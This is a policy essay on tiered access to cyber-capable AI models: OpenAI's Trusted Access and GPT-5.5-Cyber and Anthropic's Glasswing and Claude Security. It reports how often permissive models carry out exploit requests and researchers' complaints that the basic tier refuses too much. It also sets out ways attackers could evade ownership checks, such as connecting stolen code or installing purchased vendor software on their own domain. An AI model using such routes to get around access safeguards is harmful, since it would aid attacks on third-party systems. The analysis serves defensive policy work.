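OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for it and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but still refuses to attack a live website. The most permissive model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, prepares an attack on the live address the user names.

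OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly trained to refuse less and wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its August successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was also trained in specialized skills such as finding unknown flaws. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests for advanced techniques, including combining several exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% with Daybreak Blue access.

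The figures cover some of the riskiest requests, so they don't measure how well Daybreak Blue works for routine defense. But they support some security researchers' complaint, reported by The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers with unrestricted open-weight models. A defender who needs to prove that a complicated flaw is exploitable gets almost nothing extra from the basic level.

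### Restriction or adoption

The case for restricting access to a model is strongest when it can do things attackers can't yet do by other means. Anthropic wanted Glasswing to give defenders time before such models spread. The illustration supports this approach for code review, provided defenders use the time to repair their software.

Defenders probably do lose something while they wait for access. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use advanced capabilities that most defenders lack and haven't prepared for. Small defenders probably suffer most. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication for Defense Access and, from December 15, 2026, a form that resists phishing. Most businesses in the UK survey cited earlier didn't have two-factor authentication, so they would have to improve their security before the program could help them. The requirement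 is still reasonable, because a thief who took over an approved account would get a model with weaker safeguards.

Access can also depend on politics. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June because the US government was concerned about foreign nationals using them. The government later lifted the restrictions, but until then defenders who relied on these models had to work without them. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* raises the related concern that a few AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models.

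Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that helping defenders adopt AI models now deserves more attention than restricting access to them. They welcome Glasswing and Trusted Access, but think these programs focus too narrowly on managing who gets a model. A hospital with access still has to connect the model to its systems, find staff who can use it and pay for the computing power. The programs also concentrate on finding flaws, although hospitals and utilities often struggle to install patches. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to help such organizations choose other protections when patching isn't feasible.

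They also think defenders need cheaper models, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. For the same money, a hospital could run a smaller model on 25 programs instead of using Mythos on one. That would be worthwhile if most of the 25 had never had an AI review, though the smaller model would miss some of the harder flaws.

This view is convincing for defenders who haven't yet used the models that are already public. It is weaker for the makers of widely used software, who often have the staff to use a stronger model immediately and whose software flaws affect millions of people. The two policies don't conflict much in practice. OpenAI restricts access to its most permissive models but also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and later announced another $35 million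 for securing open-source software.

The input a capability needs should also influence the choice. Attackers would gain little from a model that can only analyze logs, so the developer should promote it even if it is very capable. *Asymmetry by Design* bases its decision on the model's capabilities, the defender's characteristics and the developer's goals, and those criteria might seem to call for tight restrictions on such a model.

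### Proof of control over the target

Vetting establishes who a user is, but a trustworthy user can still attack the wrong system, and an honest person may fail the checks. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about who users are, which systems they target, and whether they are authorized to target them. A third option is to let anyone use a strong model, but only on systems they can prove they control. The hospital could then search its own portal for flaws immediately, and a stranger couldn't use the service on that portal.

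Products that scan a connected repository come closest to this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Claude Security began using Mythos 5 in August. A business customer's administrator turns the product on, and a user selects a repository. The model searches the code, reports each flaw's type and severity, and suggests a repair. Users never give Mythos instructions directly, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. For help with the repair, they use whichever ordinary model their organization has. By late November, Claude Security ran on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic otherwise offers only to vetted organizations.

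OpenAI's Codex Security works similarly. It studies how an attacker might approach a particular codebase, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. According to OpenAI's own figures, which TestingCatalog relayed in June, the product scanned more than 30,000 codebases in roughly its first three months, and human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. These figures don't measure how serious the flaws were, but they show that many developers will connect their code to such a service.

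Connecting a repository proves that the user can read the code, but not that they own it. An attacker could connect a new repository containing a copy of nginx, source code stolen from a company (as intruders stole F5's), or a program reconstructed from its binary. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a scanner for "code you own", but ownership is hard to verify from the code itself.

Anthropic argues that limiting what a user receives to something like a patch or an alert makes the risk much lower. This seems right for an unskilled criminal, who may not know what to do with a patch. But a skilled attacker can work back from the patch to the flaw. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing each connected repository with public projects and sending any findings in shared code only to the maintainers. That would better protect open-source software, but it wouldn't help with stolen private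 code and would add to the maintainers' backlog.

For a live website, the service could ask the user to place a random code in the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can change. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already use this kind of check. Anthropic's program has a similar one for cloud customers, who must run a command or create a special role in their Amazon, Google or Microsoft account before they apply, to prove that they are its administrator. But this verifies the account through which they use the model, not the system they plan to test. For penetration tests by in-house and government teams, Anthropic instead requires confirmation that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. OpenAI likewise uses legal attestations and monitoring, along with identity checks.

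Control of a website also doesn't make all the software on it safe to test. If the hospital bought its portal from a vendor, many other hospitals may use the same software. A criminal could buy a copy, install it on their own domain, pass the check and use the results against everyone else who runs it. Proof of control is most reliable for systems that exist in only one place, such as a portal the hospital wrote itself, as long as the person hasn't stolen the code or an administrator's password.

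Many hospitals also pay outside firms to test their systems. Anthropic requires these firms to apply separately before they use its program for customers. It currently approves services in which the firm's staff run the model and customers receive only reviewed results, and some defensive products that customers can't direct. Separate approval is slower than giving the firm a general license, but it lets a hospital benefit from a strong model without passing the checks itself.

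Requiring users to prove they control a system doesn't limit an attacker who has an open-weight model. It would still help, because a developer could offer its best model to all system owners at once while restricting direct access to the model. The order of access then matters less when outsiders have no copy of the target and can't learn much by probing it. For open-source and widely sold software, defenders still need access before attackers do. The table compares the main capabilities on this basis.

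| Capability | Input it needs | How attackers can substitute for the input | Importance of sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review of open-source software | Public source code | They don't need to | High |
| Code review of private software | The owner's source code | Probing the live service, analyzing a binary if they can get one, or stealing the code | Moderate to high, because one flaw may be enough |
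| Binary analysis | A copy of the compiled program | They don't need to for software they can download or buy | High, especially before users install a patch |
| Log analysis | One organization's records of events | Hardly at all until they are inside the network | Low, though they can use the model to practice avoiding detection |
| Outbreak detection | Patient records, often from several hospitals | Public data is a poor replacement | Very low for a specialized model |
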